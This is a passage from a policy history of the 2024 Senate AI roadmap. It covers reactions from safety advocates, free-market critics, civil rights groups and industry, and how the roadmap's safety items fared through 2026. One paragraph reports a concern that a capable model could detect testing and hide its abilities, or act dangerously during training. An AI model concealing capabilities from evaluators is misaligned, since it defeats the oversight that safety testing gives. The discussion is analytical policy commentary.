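Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had reviewed the Center for AI Policy's bill, went through the roadmap clause by clause in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* and liked it much more than Green-Lowe had. He was dismayed that the senators used the words "existential" and "catastrophic" only in the appendix. But he found that the roadmap included eight of the policies he considered most important, among them safety testing before release, export controls on AI systems and security mechanisms on chips.

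He argued that each of the eight makes sense on ordinary security grounds, so a senator could support it without believing in a risk of human extinction. He found it hard not to consider the result a win, and wrote that "at bare minimum, it is not a loss".

Mowshowitz inferred from the roadmap's mixture of strong ideas and mild wording that at least one person involved cared about severe risks and that others were too sceptical to say so openly. This fits the group's known need for consensus, but it is a guess based on the text.

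Mowshowitz's count was generous, because the senators had proposed only to work out when a testing requirement might be justified. His list also leaves out licensing, which Bengio, Russell and Bourgon had all wanted. He knew how weak the roadmap's verbs were and described the whole document as "encouraging another group to consider maybe someone doing something". His satisfaction came partly from low expectations, since he wrote that the roadmap was closer to what he wanted than he had expected.

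His main worry was that the senators relied too much on tests. Testers may miss a dangerous ability because they prompted the model badly or didn't give it a little extra training. A more capable model might detect that it was being tested and hide what it could do, or it might do something dangerous during training, before the tests began. He also pointed out that the senators treated release as the moment of danger, and doubted that they were ready to think about problems that arise earlier.

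Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, had a similar first reaction. According to Mowshowitz, Wildeford's biggest takeaway was that a capabilities-based regime places a huge burden on evaluations, and he highlighted the funding for NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security. NIST was supposed to help develop the evaluations, so the senators' preferred kind of regulation depended heavily on its funding. Wildeford and Tim Fist, a researcher on AI hardware, both singled out the proposed investigation of security mechanisms on chips, which could limit who can train or run a powerful model even if evaluations had missed some of its capabilities.

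### Why opponents of regulation were pleased too

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who had attended the same forum as Tegmark, reached the opposite conclusion from Mowshowitz. In a Bloomberg column, which appeared in The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), he wrote that people would remember May 2024 as the month that "the AI safety movement died". He thought the roadmap showed that the federal government was "more interested in accelerating AI than hindering it" and that lawmakers preferred the risks of American AI to those of falling behind China. He was milder on his blog, Marginal Revolution, where he wrote in *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024) that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement but that safety work would continue.

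Besides the roadmap, Cowen's evidence included rising stock markets, better products from the main AI companies, and the lack of papers in leading scientific journals predicting the end of the world. He thought people make a technology safe by using it and fixing problems as they appear, as they did with the printing press. Bengio had told the senators that AI might be different because the first serious failure could be irreversible.

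In the same column, Cowen complained that hundreds of state bills were the biggest obstacle to AI development, including one in California that he said would require prior approval for advanced systems. This was probably SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic harm from frontier models. The bill was still pending in the home state of most leading AI companies, so the safety movement was not dead, whatever had happened to it in the Senate. In *AI #65*, Mowshowitz wrote that the timing of Cowen's announcement could hardly have been worse. Cowen noted that he had drafted the column before some of that month's controversies at OpenAI.

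Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed what the senators had left out. He noted that they had largely avoided a new AI regulator, licensing and compulsory audits, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*. Mowshowitz reported that Thierer was also glad that the roadmap did not mention existential risk by name. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance was pleased for the same reason, and in *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap* (2024) he credited the Senate with drowning out some of the noise from "AI doomsayers".

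Thierer did not treat licensing as ruled out, however. On 4 June he testified to the Joint Economic Committee, which Heinrich chaired. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2024), he asked Congress for a moratorium on new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes.

Both sides found something to like in the clause on pre-deployment evaluation. Mowshowitz, focusing on its subject, counted it among the most important safety proposals. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Senate's AI Roadmap Released*, preferred it to the European approach because the senators had not required any tests.

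The two sides also drew different conclusions from the missing vocabulary. Cowen and Thierer thought it showed which way opinion was moving, since the four senators had spent an afternoon's worth of forum time on doomsday and then barely mentioned it. Mowshowitz saw a drafting choice that might protect good ideas from ridicule. Both could be right, because senators usually avoid a word when they expect to lose support by using it.

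Matthew Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at George Mason's Mercatus Center, shared Thierer's dislike of heavy regulation but read the text much as Mowshowitz did. He told Miller and Hendrix (2024), for *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, that several provisions dealt with "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", and named the export controls and the scheme modelled on nuclear secrets. Mittelsteadt had no reason to flatter safety advocates, so his reading suggests that the document did reflect their concerns, as Mowshowitz thought.

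### Civil rights groups and the "stalling tactic"

Miller and Hendrix collected twenty statements, most of them hostile. Most came from civil rights, consumer and accountability groups, and none came from an organisation that works mainly on catastrophic risk.

Alondra Nelson, who had led the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and attended the second forum, criticized the roadmap because it "starts where many attempts at landmark legislation end", meaning that compromise had already weakened it before anyone had written a bill. Her criticism also applies to catastrophic risk, since committees would have to bargain again over any bill and the four senators had left them little to concede.

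Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complained that the senators had merely acknowledged that "some have concerns" about discrimination. He wanted audits of automated decisions, notice to the people affected, and a requirement that companies shut down systems whose harms they could not fix. Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. Safety advocates had made a similar complaint about the word "existential". In *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024), the privacy group EPIC called the document a roadmap for developing AI but not for regulating it.

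Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made the most serious accusation. They said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" that diverted momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. This describes an effect, and they gave no evidence that the four senators intended it. Whether the forums delayed regulation depends on what would have happened without them. Blumenthal and Hawley announced their licensing framework before the first forum, and Romney's group published another before the roadmap came out, so the forums did not stop senators from making proposals, but they may have given others an excuse to wait for Schumer.

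On 20 May, AI Now and other groups published a reply, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), which they called a shadow report. *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy* (Hendrix, 2024) describes it as a collection of research and policy proposals from academics and campaigners. According to Axios (2024), the report warned that a legislative process with industry "in the driver's seat" would fail the public and make existing harms worse. EPIC (2024) said that it and 52 other organisations and advocates were behind the report, while the Economic Security Project's *New Shadow Report Addresses Gaps in the Senate Roadmap for AI* (2024) mentions a dozen organisations. The smaller number probably refers to contributors, of whom the report names thirteen, and the larger one includes people and groups that only signed.

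Of the shadow report's thirteen contributors, only the racial justice group Color Of Change appears on the Senate AI Working Group's list of forum participants. Public Knowledge, a consumer group whose president had attended the sixth forum, called the roadmap an important step forward but also supported many of the shadow report's goals.

### Where the complaints matched and where they conflicted

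These groups and the safety advocates wanted some of the same measures. Kak and West asked for rules that make companies "demonstrate products are safe before they release them", a demand consistent with Bengio's views. Public Knowledge wanted an expert digital regulator, and the Future of Life Institute wanted a federal authority for advanced AI. The ACLU objected to new military and intelligence uses of AI without firm safeguards. The Future of Life Institute asked Congress to require meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and to keep nuclear launch systems separate from a new military command network.

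Safety advocates and others disagreed about which dangers regulation should address first. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who had attended the first forum, wanted protection against "known harms that occur every day", such as a faulty system denying someone a job or a home, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*. A testing law could cover both a biased hiring program and a model that helps people make pathogens, but the tests would be quite different, and a committee with little time might write only one of them.

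They also disagreed about the $32 billion a year in spending. Kak and West feared that it would strengthen the companies that already own the computing infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute did not oppose the spending and wanted some of it to go to safety research and secure chips. Some of the firmest objections came from free-market critics such as Londoño, who called most of the spending a poor use of taxpayers' money.

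The roadmap's treatment of open-source models drew criticism from unlikely allies. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the lack of serious discussion of open source showed a bias towards those companies. Collin McCune, who ran government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, told Axios (2024) that this lack of discussion was his firm's biggest disappointment. The Future of Life Institute also wanted Congress to address open models, but by requiring developers to test them and take responsibility for some kinds of misuse, which Greer and Andreessen Horowitz would probably both have opposed.

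The senators put most of their strongest ideas on catastrophic risk in the national security section, including the possibility of classifying the most dangerous systems. This raised a further difficulty because civil liberties groups distrusted the security agencies, and classification would have made it harder for outsiders to examine a system for any kind of harm.

### Support from industry

Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, praised the roadmap and promised to "help bring this roadmap to life". IBM had helped lead the lobbying campaign against strict rules for frontier models. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, was glad that the roadmap contained no "AI scaremongering" and did not call for a single federal AI regulator.

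Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked with Nelson on the Blueprint, thought this applause was damning because it came from the groups that gained most from inaction. The applause is fairly good evidence that the roadmap would not soon impose new duties on any company. But companies had other reasons to be pleased. Victoria Espinel, who heads the software trade group BSA, told Roll Call that she welcomed the focus on innovation and the call for a federal privacy law, which would place duties on her members.

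Hodan Omaar, who had been sceptical of doomsday talk at the eighth forum, also approved. She thought Congress was learning from Europe's mistake of regulating too strictly, and urged it to use guidelines and incentives where those would be enough. In her statement to Miller and Hendrix, she did not mention the AGI institute she had proposed in December.

### Were the advocates who took part disappointed?

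There is little public evidence that safety advocates who had worked with the senators in private felt let down by the roadmap.

Green-Lowe, the angriest of them, was not a forum guest, and nobody else from the Center for AI Policy is on the participant list. The group did lobby Congress, and in a later appeal for funds Green-Lowe described its mission as directly convincing Congress to pass strong safety legislation. He may well have spoken to the four senators' offices, but he does not mention doing so in his statement on the roadmap. The Center later closed, and *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* attributes this partly to hiring mistakes and partly to wider problems, including funders' decisions.

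Tegmark took part, and his response was mixed. In a paper a month later, his institute was polite about the senators but impatient with their method. The public statement alone doesn't show whether the politeness was sincere approval of a first step or tactful disappointment from people who hoped to meet the senators again.

Bourgon, Russell and Bengio had made the fullest case for binding oversight at the eighth forum, so their opinions of the roadmap would be the most informative. None of the three appears in Miller and Hendrix's collection. Mowshowitz looked for detailed responses from all sides and discussed only five, none of them theirs. They may have given their views elsewhere, or only in private.

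Disappointment among other forum guests is much easier to document. Janet Haven, who attended the eighth forum, called the roadmap "a warmed-over white paper". Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, who attended the fifth, compared it to a treadmill. Rashad Robinson of Color Of Change said that Schumer was not taking AI seriously. Rumman Chowdhury, who attended the first forum, wanted more on criminal justice and on apps that track women's health, but told Roll Call that she had expected such shortcomings in a bipartisan guidance document written in an election year. Andreessen Horowitz, which sent people to two forums, was disappointed for nearly the opposite reason.

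Some people worried about AI risk were frustrated with their own side. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with safety advocates, readers discussed Politico's report on industry lobbying, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. One was appalled that lobbyists could shut down so much careful work. The discussion also included a complaint that safety advocates had not explained the risks clearly enough, and a suggestion that some of their arguments for a pause were weak. These commenters were reacting to the lobbying campaign, and nothing they wrote shows that they had dealt with the working group.

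Two former Senate aides defended the process in the Washington Post article *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead*. Tony Samp said that critics who expected a comprehensive law ignored political realities and misunderstood what the forums were for. Reggie Babin, once Schumer's chief counsel, thought the working group had achieved its goals. By then both worked at law firms and had lobbied for technology companies, including OpenAI for Samp and Adobe for Babin.

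Samp's defence raises the question of what the advocates had been led to expect. Bourgon would have had good reason to feel let down in May if a senator's staff had told him that licensing was under serious consideration. But if they had told him from the start that the group would only write advice for committees, he might have been pleasantly surprised that the roadmap mentioned chip security and AGI at all. None of the published statements describes such a conversation, so the question can't be answered from them.

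## What became of the roadmap's safety proposals

By December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring companies to test a frontier model before releasing it. The executive branch had acted on more of the roadmap's safety items than Congress had, mostly by using existing powers or asking companies to volunteer. Few of the people behind those steps mentioned the roadmap, and some credited other sources.

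The table shows how far each item got. "Taken up by Congress" means that members introduced a bill, not that it became law.

| Roadmap item | Status in December 2026 | Furthest point reached | Did the roadmap cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the AI Safety Institute | Done by Congress, on a small scale | Up to $10 million for 2024 and again for 2026 | Not the first sum, which came earlier |
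| Testing methods and standards | Done by the executive branch | Voluntary testing by the institute, now called CAISI | No, the institute already existed |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Done by the executive branch, as a voluntary scheme | An unpublished federal framework, finished by August 2026 | No known link |
| Company testing, and holding back systems that fail | Done by states, in part | California and New York laws on large developers' safety plans | No known link |
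| Capabilities-based risk regime, with proxy measures | Taken up by Congress | Bills that combine a compute threshold with tests for dangerous capabilities | Unlikely, since the first grew out of a rival framework |
| Research on AI risks | Taken up by Congress | A bill that cleared committee in July 2024 and then lapsed | No, the bill dates from 2023 |
| Open and closed release of models | Done by the executive branch | A Commerce Department study of July 2024 | No, President Biden had ordered it in 2023 |
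| Information-sharing centre | Taken up by the executive branch | A recommendation in a White House plan of July 2025 | No known link |
| Liability | Taken up by Congress | The AI LEAD Act, a bill of September 2025 | No known link |
| AGI | Done by Congress, in part | A Pentagon committee required by the defence act for 2026 | No known link |
| AI and bioweapons | Taken up by Congress and the executive branch | Some of a biotechnology commission's advice, in the same defence act | Unlikely, since the commission had its own route to Congress |
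| Security mechanisms on chips | Taken up by Congress | The Chip Security Act, a bill of May 2025 | No known link |
| Money for export enforcement | Done by Congress | A 25 per cent increase for 2026 | No known link |
| Export controls on AI systems | Done by the executive branch | A rule withdrawn after four months, then a 19-day action against two models | No known link |
| Classifying the most dangerous systems | Dropped, apart from a Pentagon review | A duty to identify models that would be dangerous in an adversary's hands | Possibly, since the wording is similar |

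### The Commerce Committee's votes and the failed year-end deal

Much of the safety agenda depended on the Senate Commerce Committee because it oversees NIST, and therefore the AI Safety Institute. The committee pulled Cantwell and Young's Future of AI Innovation Act and the CREATE AI Act from a voting session planned for May 2024, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). After several postponements, the committee approved ten AI bills on 31 July, nine of them by voice vote. The tenth, the CREATE AI Act, passed by 19 votes to 7, according to the Senate Commerce Committee (2024).

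The newsletter Transformer described three that dealt with testing or risk:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, and had it write voluntary guidelines and set up testbeds with the national laboratories.
- The Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy AI Act would have had NIST write guidelines for outside evaluators who check AI companies' work.
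- The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act would have required companies that deploy "critical-impact" AI to assess its risks.

Only the third would have placed a duty on companies, and it covered sensitive uses of AI, not the training of frontier models. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the first that week.

Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, told his colleagues that "these existential dangers are all theoretical" and that companies were exaggerating them. He proposed replacing Cantwell and Young's bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order and anything like it, but no other senator supported him, according to Axios (2024). He won an amendment to stop federal agencies from telling developers to design AI equitably or assess it for unequal effects.

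There is little sign that the roadmap caused the votes that followed it. The CREATE AI Act and the accountability bill dated from 2023, and Cantwell and Young had introduced their bill a month before the roadmap. Cantwell said their bill built on recommendations from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a panel that advises the president, according to *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill*, from Senator Blackburn's office. Axios credited the roadmap with setting the stage for committee votes, and it may well have added some urgency, but the Commerce Committee had already planned to vote on two of the main bills in May.

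The committee acted just before the August recess, leaving little time for full Senate votes. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) guessed that Schumer would try to attach AI provisions to must-pass legislation, such as the annual defence and spending bills. Another law firm, Steptoe, had warned in May that this was unlikely to work for anything important, because members would not risk losing votes for the must-pass bills.

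Schumer and Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson negotiated over a package that could have included research bills, according to Axios (2024). The proposal to put the AI Safety Institute into law had the best chance of passing. Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the organisations that wrote to Congress in October to support it, and Rounds co-sponsored the Senate bill, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. The roadmap had not asked for such a law, but at least two of its four signatories were now sponsoring one. Obernolte, who sponsored the House version, was "highly confident" that at least part of it would pass.

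Republicans then won the Senate in the November election. Axios (2024) pointed out that they had little reason to bargain with Democrats when they could wait two months and control the chamber. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from more than a year of work. Axios also reported that a few Republicans, including Cruz, had blocked several AI bills that had broad support from both parties and industry. Cruz saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. Young offered to rename or edit the bill, and said nobody had ever made a substantive objection.

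The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. Negotiators left it out of the defence bill, and the year-end spending bill contained none of the AI regulation bills their sponsors had fought for, according to Axios (2024). Cantwell formally sent the accountability bill to the full Senate on 18 December, about two weeks before the Congress ended and every pending bill lapsed (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, 2024).

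### What reached the defence act

Congress passed the defence act for fiscal year 2025 on the same day. Its AI provisions mostly promoted military use of AI and did not substantially regulate it (Mintz, *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*, 2024). The act also established an AI Security Center within the National Security Agency (NSA) (Axios, 2024).

The Center for AI Policy, which had called the roadmap a road to nowhere, praised several provisions of the annual defense authorization act in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. One stated that AI should not compromise the safeguards on nuclear weapons, including the need for human action to carry out a president's decision to use them. Another required a Pentagon council to identify AI models that "could pose a national security risk if accessed by an adversary" and to develop strategies to keep them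 from adversaries.

That second provision is the best candidate for a direct effect of the roadmap. The Senate AI Working Group had asked for a way to determine when a system, "if acquired by an adversary", would pose a grave risk to national security. Rounds sat on the Armed Services Committee, which helped write the defence act, so he could easily have brought the idea into it. But "adversary" and "national security risk" are stock phrases in defence legislation, and nobody has published a drafting history that would show whether the provision came from the roadmap. The Pentagon council also lacked the drastic power in the senators' idea, which was to classify a private company's model.

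The Center for AI Policy complained that the act dealt with enemies using AI but not with "the inherent risks posed by malfunctioning AI". The roadmap also focused more on enemies using AI than on AI malfunctioning.

### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

On 19 December 2024, Romney, Reed, Moran and King turned their April framework into a bill, with the Democrat Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor. U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) answers most of the questions that the roadmap's clause on pre-deployment evaluation left to committees:

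- Which models: those the April framework would have covered, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, if they are available to American users.
- Who tests: the developer, using an evaluation designed by a new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.
- What counts as dangerous: an increase in risk over what a person could do without the model.
- What happens after a bad result: the office may prohibit deployment, but must explain why, and the developer may appeal to the Commerce Secretary.
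- How long it takes: 90 days for a review.
- What enforces it: fines of up to $1 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model.

The third point matters because Titus had told the senators at the eighth forum that nobody was measuring how much AI added to what people could already find. The bill would have required the government to establish that baseline. It would also have authorised $50 million for the office, five times what Congress had given the AI Safety Institute.

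The bill had two large gaps. It defined "deploy" as giving people outside the company access, so a developer could have used a dangerous model internally without a review. The evaluations could test only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The sponsors had not taken up the request from Bourgon's institute to cover loss of control, except by requiring a study of "unforeseen challenges" every two years.

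The bill went to the Commerce Committee and no further. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists its introduction as the only action. Romney was about to retire, and the bill could not have passed in the roughly two weeks before it lapsed, so the sponsors must have meant it as a model for later Congresses.

The bill's findings cite federal agencies, the NSCAI and a September 2023 Senate hearing, but not the roadmap. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, says the sponsors based the bill on their own earlier framework. The most detailed testing bill of that Congress therefore came from a proposal that the four senators who wrote the roadmap had received but not endorsed.

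### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

In 2024 Young was broadly satisfied with the steps the government had already taken on AI. President Trump revoked the main one, Biden's executive order, on 20 January 2025, so companies no longer had to report their safety tests to the government.

The AI Safety Institute survived. In August 2024 it had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before and after release, and by the end of that year it had published tests of one model from each company. The roadmap had discussed this kind of pre-deployment evaluation, but companies could refuse the tests. The institute came out of Biden's AI policy and began this work without waiting for the committees.

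In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI remained the AI companies' contact for voluntary testing, and the department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This focus was narrower than AI safety as a whole, but it covered much of what the roadmap had said about catastrophic risk.

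The budget of CAISI, NIST's frontier-testing centre, hardly changed from the $10 million of 2024. For 2026 Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. That is at most about 0.5% of NIST's $1.85 billion budget for the year. In a letter, U.S. House members (2026) asked the appropriations committees to fully fund NIST's AI work in the following year's budget.

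In June 2026, the House Science Committee revived the effort to put the centre into law, voting unanimously for a bill by Obernolte. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. The committee also voted 29 to 0 to put the National AI Research Resource into law, as the CREATE AI Act would have done two years earlier. Both bills still needed votes in the full House and then the Senate.

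An authorisation would not by itself solve the centre's funding problem. Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House AI task force, told NOTUS that the 2024 version was "just noise" if it didn't come with more money.

The centre also became less useful to outsiders. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of models (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

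### Sharing information about dangers

The roadmap had asked committees only to explore whether AI needed an Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and recommended that the Department of Homeland Security set one up. Its proposal, presented as the administration's own idea, concerned threats to the security of critical infrastructure, a narrower subject than the "monitoring of AI risks" the senators had in mind.

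Congress considered related measures in 2026. A draft bill by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That law protects companies from some legal risks when they share warnings about cyberattacks. The House Science Committee approved a bill for a voluntary NIST programme to track flaws in AI systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about a serious incident after receiving a report of one, De Mooy noted.

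Voluntary schemes would still let a company keep quiet. As De Mooy describes the incident bill, its duty falls on the department once someone has reported an incident to it.

### Chips and export enforcement

The senators wanted committees to investigate whether security mechanisms on AI chips were feasible. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act without waiting for such an investigation. The bill would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before companies could export them. Foster was among the sponsors of a House version, and the AI Action Plan also supported exploring location checks. There is no record that Congress has enacted the requirement.

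The bill's purpose was to stop smuggling to China. Chips inside the United States could have gone on training any model their owners chose.

Congress did provide money for export-control enforcement. Its spending law for 2026 raised the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office responsible for those controls, by a quarter to $235 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Of the roadmap's safety requests, the one for enforcement funding came closest to being met in full. The group had itself lobbied for the increase and attributed much of the case for it to reports of chip smuggling, so Congress had reasons to act apart from the roadmap.

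### Biological weapons and AGI

The roadmap had referred committees to the advice of two commissions on biological weapons. Young chaired one of them, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which published its final report in April 2025. Congress included some of its recommendations in the defence act for 2026. The commission had its own staff and access to the armed services committees, so Congress would probably have adopted those recommendations even if the roadmap had not mentioned the commission.

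The executive branch, rather than Congress, took up screening of DNA orders, which Titus had supported. In April 2024, two weeks before the roadmap, the Biden White House published a screening framework for laboratories that buy synthetic DNA with federal money. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise it, and the AI Action Plan called for a screening requirement with real enforcement.

The defence act for 2026 also dealt with AGI, by requiring the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee's job includes analysing how close advanced AI might be to AGI and what the military should do about it. In the roadmap, senators had asked congressional committees for a similar analysis, followed by a policy for the whole country. The Pentagon's committee is concerned with defence, and Tech Policy Press summarised the act's AI provisions as covering how military and intelligence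 agencies assess and use AI systems.

### Export controls on models

The roadmap asked for a framework for determining "when, or if" to place export controls on powerful AI systems, but the Commerce Department imposed controls without one.

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule limited chip sales and required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to many countries. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. A department study of July 2024 had recommended monitoring such open models before restricting them.

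The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Officials said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

Thirteen months later the same department used export controls far more forcefully. On 12 June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). De Mooy wrote that organisations building on the models discovered, without warning, that the government could cut off a critical supplier, and that it had published neither its criteria nor a path for reinstatement.

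This was probably the most forceful action the federal government had taken against a frontier model, and it required no new law. The Senate AI Working Group had noted in the roadmap that the Commerce Secretary held "broad and exclusive authority" over export controls on critical technologies, including software. The action fell within the roadmap's subject, but the senators' request for a published framework had gone unanswered. Anthropic might have learned from such a framework in advance which capabilities would trigger an order.

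### The 2026 testing framework

Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, instructed a group led by the NSA to develop a framework for companies to give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing".

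The White House met its 1 August deadline for the AI framework but refused to disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would use it (Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework tests models' hacking abilities. By September a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework's text published. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview given to others. In October Conner found that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials were still withholding it.

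In 2024 the four senators wanted to know "what circumstances would warrant a requirement" to evaluate a model before deployment. Two years later, the government presumably had an answer, at least for cyberattacks, but Congress and the public could not read it, and there was no formal requirement.

It is unclear how voluntary the scheme is in practice. In the weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 for two weeks at the government's request, and Anthropic had just lost the use of two models under export law. De Mooy thought the companies had probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Conner described the result as a de facto licensing system. A company that risks an export order by refusing has little choice, though outsiders cannot tell without the text what the government would do to a company that refused.

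De Mooy accepted that reviewing frontier models before release was reasonable, but objected to the discretion involved. She asked what makes a model subject to review, how long a review may last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, with no published criteria for choosing them. Romney's group had answered most of these questions in its 2024 bill, which included a compute threshold, a 90-day limit, written explanations, an appeal and annual statistics for Congress. The bill would have given the government more power over dangerous models while better protecting developers from arbitrary use of that power.

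De Mooy's account of how the framework arose does not mention the roadmap. The framework's focus on hacking also suggests a different origin, because the roadmap had singled out bioweapons. By 2026, AI models' ability to break into computer systems had become the more urgent worry in Washington.

### Later bills for binding oversight

In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. Unlike Romney's bill, it covers loss of control as well as misuse by criminals and hostile states. It would also require the department to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress. The roadmap is an unlikely source for the bill, because the two senators had published their first licensing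 framework before the Insight Forums began and Hawley had boycotted the forums.

The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. It had not become law by August 2026, when De Mooy wrote that the government still had no statutory authority to force companies to hand over their models. In September 2025, Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin also sponsored the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue the makers of defective AI systems.

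Obernolte and Trahan published their draft on 4 June 2026 as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Combining audits with a freeze on state laws gave both sides something to oppose, but it made political sense because companies that disliked audits might accept them in exchange for relief from state laws.

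Senate Republicans were trying to assemble their own package. The two chambers had not settled their differences by 21 July, and Duball (2026) calculated that they had only 33 shared working days left that year.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the strictest proposal so far, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The roadmap had called for a definition of AGI and an estimate of its risks before any policy, but the bill would act without waiting for the estimate.

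The bill has not become law. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a ban, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the Congress that meets in January 2027. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse, as the 2024 bills did.

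## What access to the forums won

Bengio, Russell and Bourgon each spent two hours in a room with the senators who were preparing the roadmap. This access meant that decision-makers heard their case. It is harder to show that they influenced what the senators did, because a senator may listen and do nothing, or may have unrelated reasons for doing what a guest asked.

### How to test for influence

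One way to tell the two apart is to follow a single request and ask four questions about it:

1. Did a guest ask for it?
2. Did the senators put it in the roadmap, and how firmly?
3. Did it become law?
4. Would the same thing have happened if nobody had asked?

People who claim credit for a policy tend not to ask whether it would have happened without them. If the senators already intended to do something, a forum guest who asked for it would see the request in the roadmap without having influenced anyone. Comparing guests' requests with the roadmap can also miss influence. The roadmap wouldn't show that a guest had talked the senators out of a bad idea, and a senator whose views changed in 2023 might not act on them until a vote years later.

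One request was for mandatory testing before release, which would have put a legal duty on companies, while another was for AI Safety Institute funding, which would have required nothing of them.

### Mandatory testing before release

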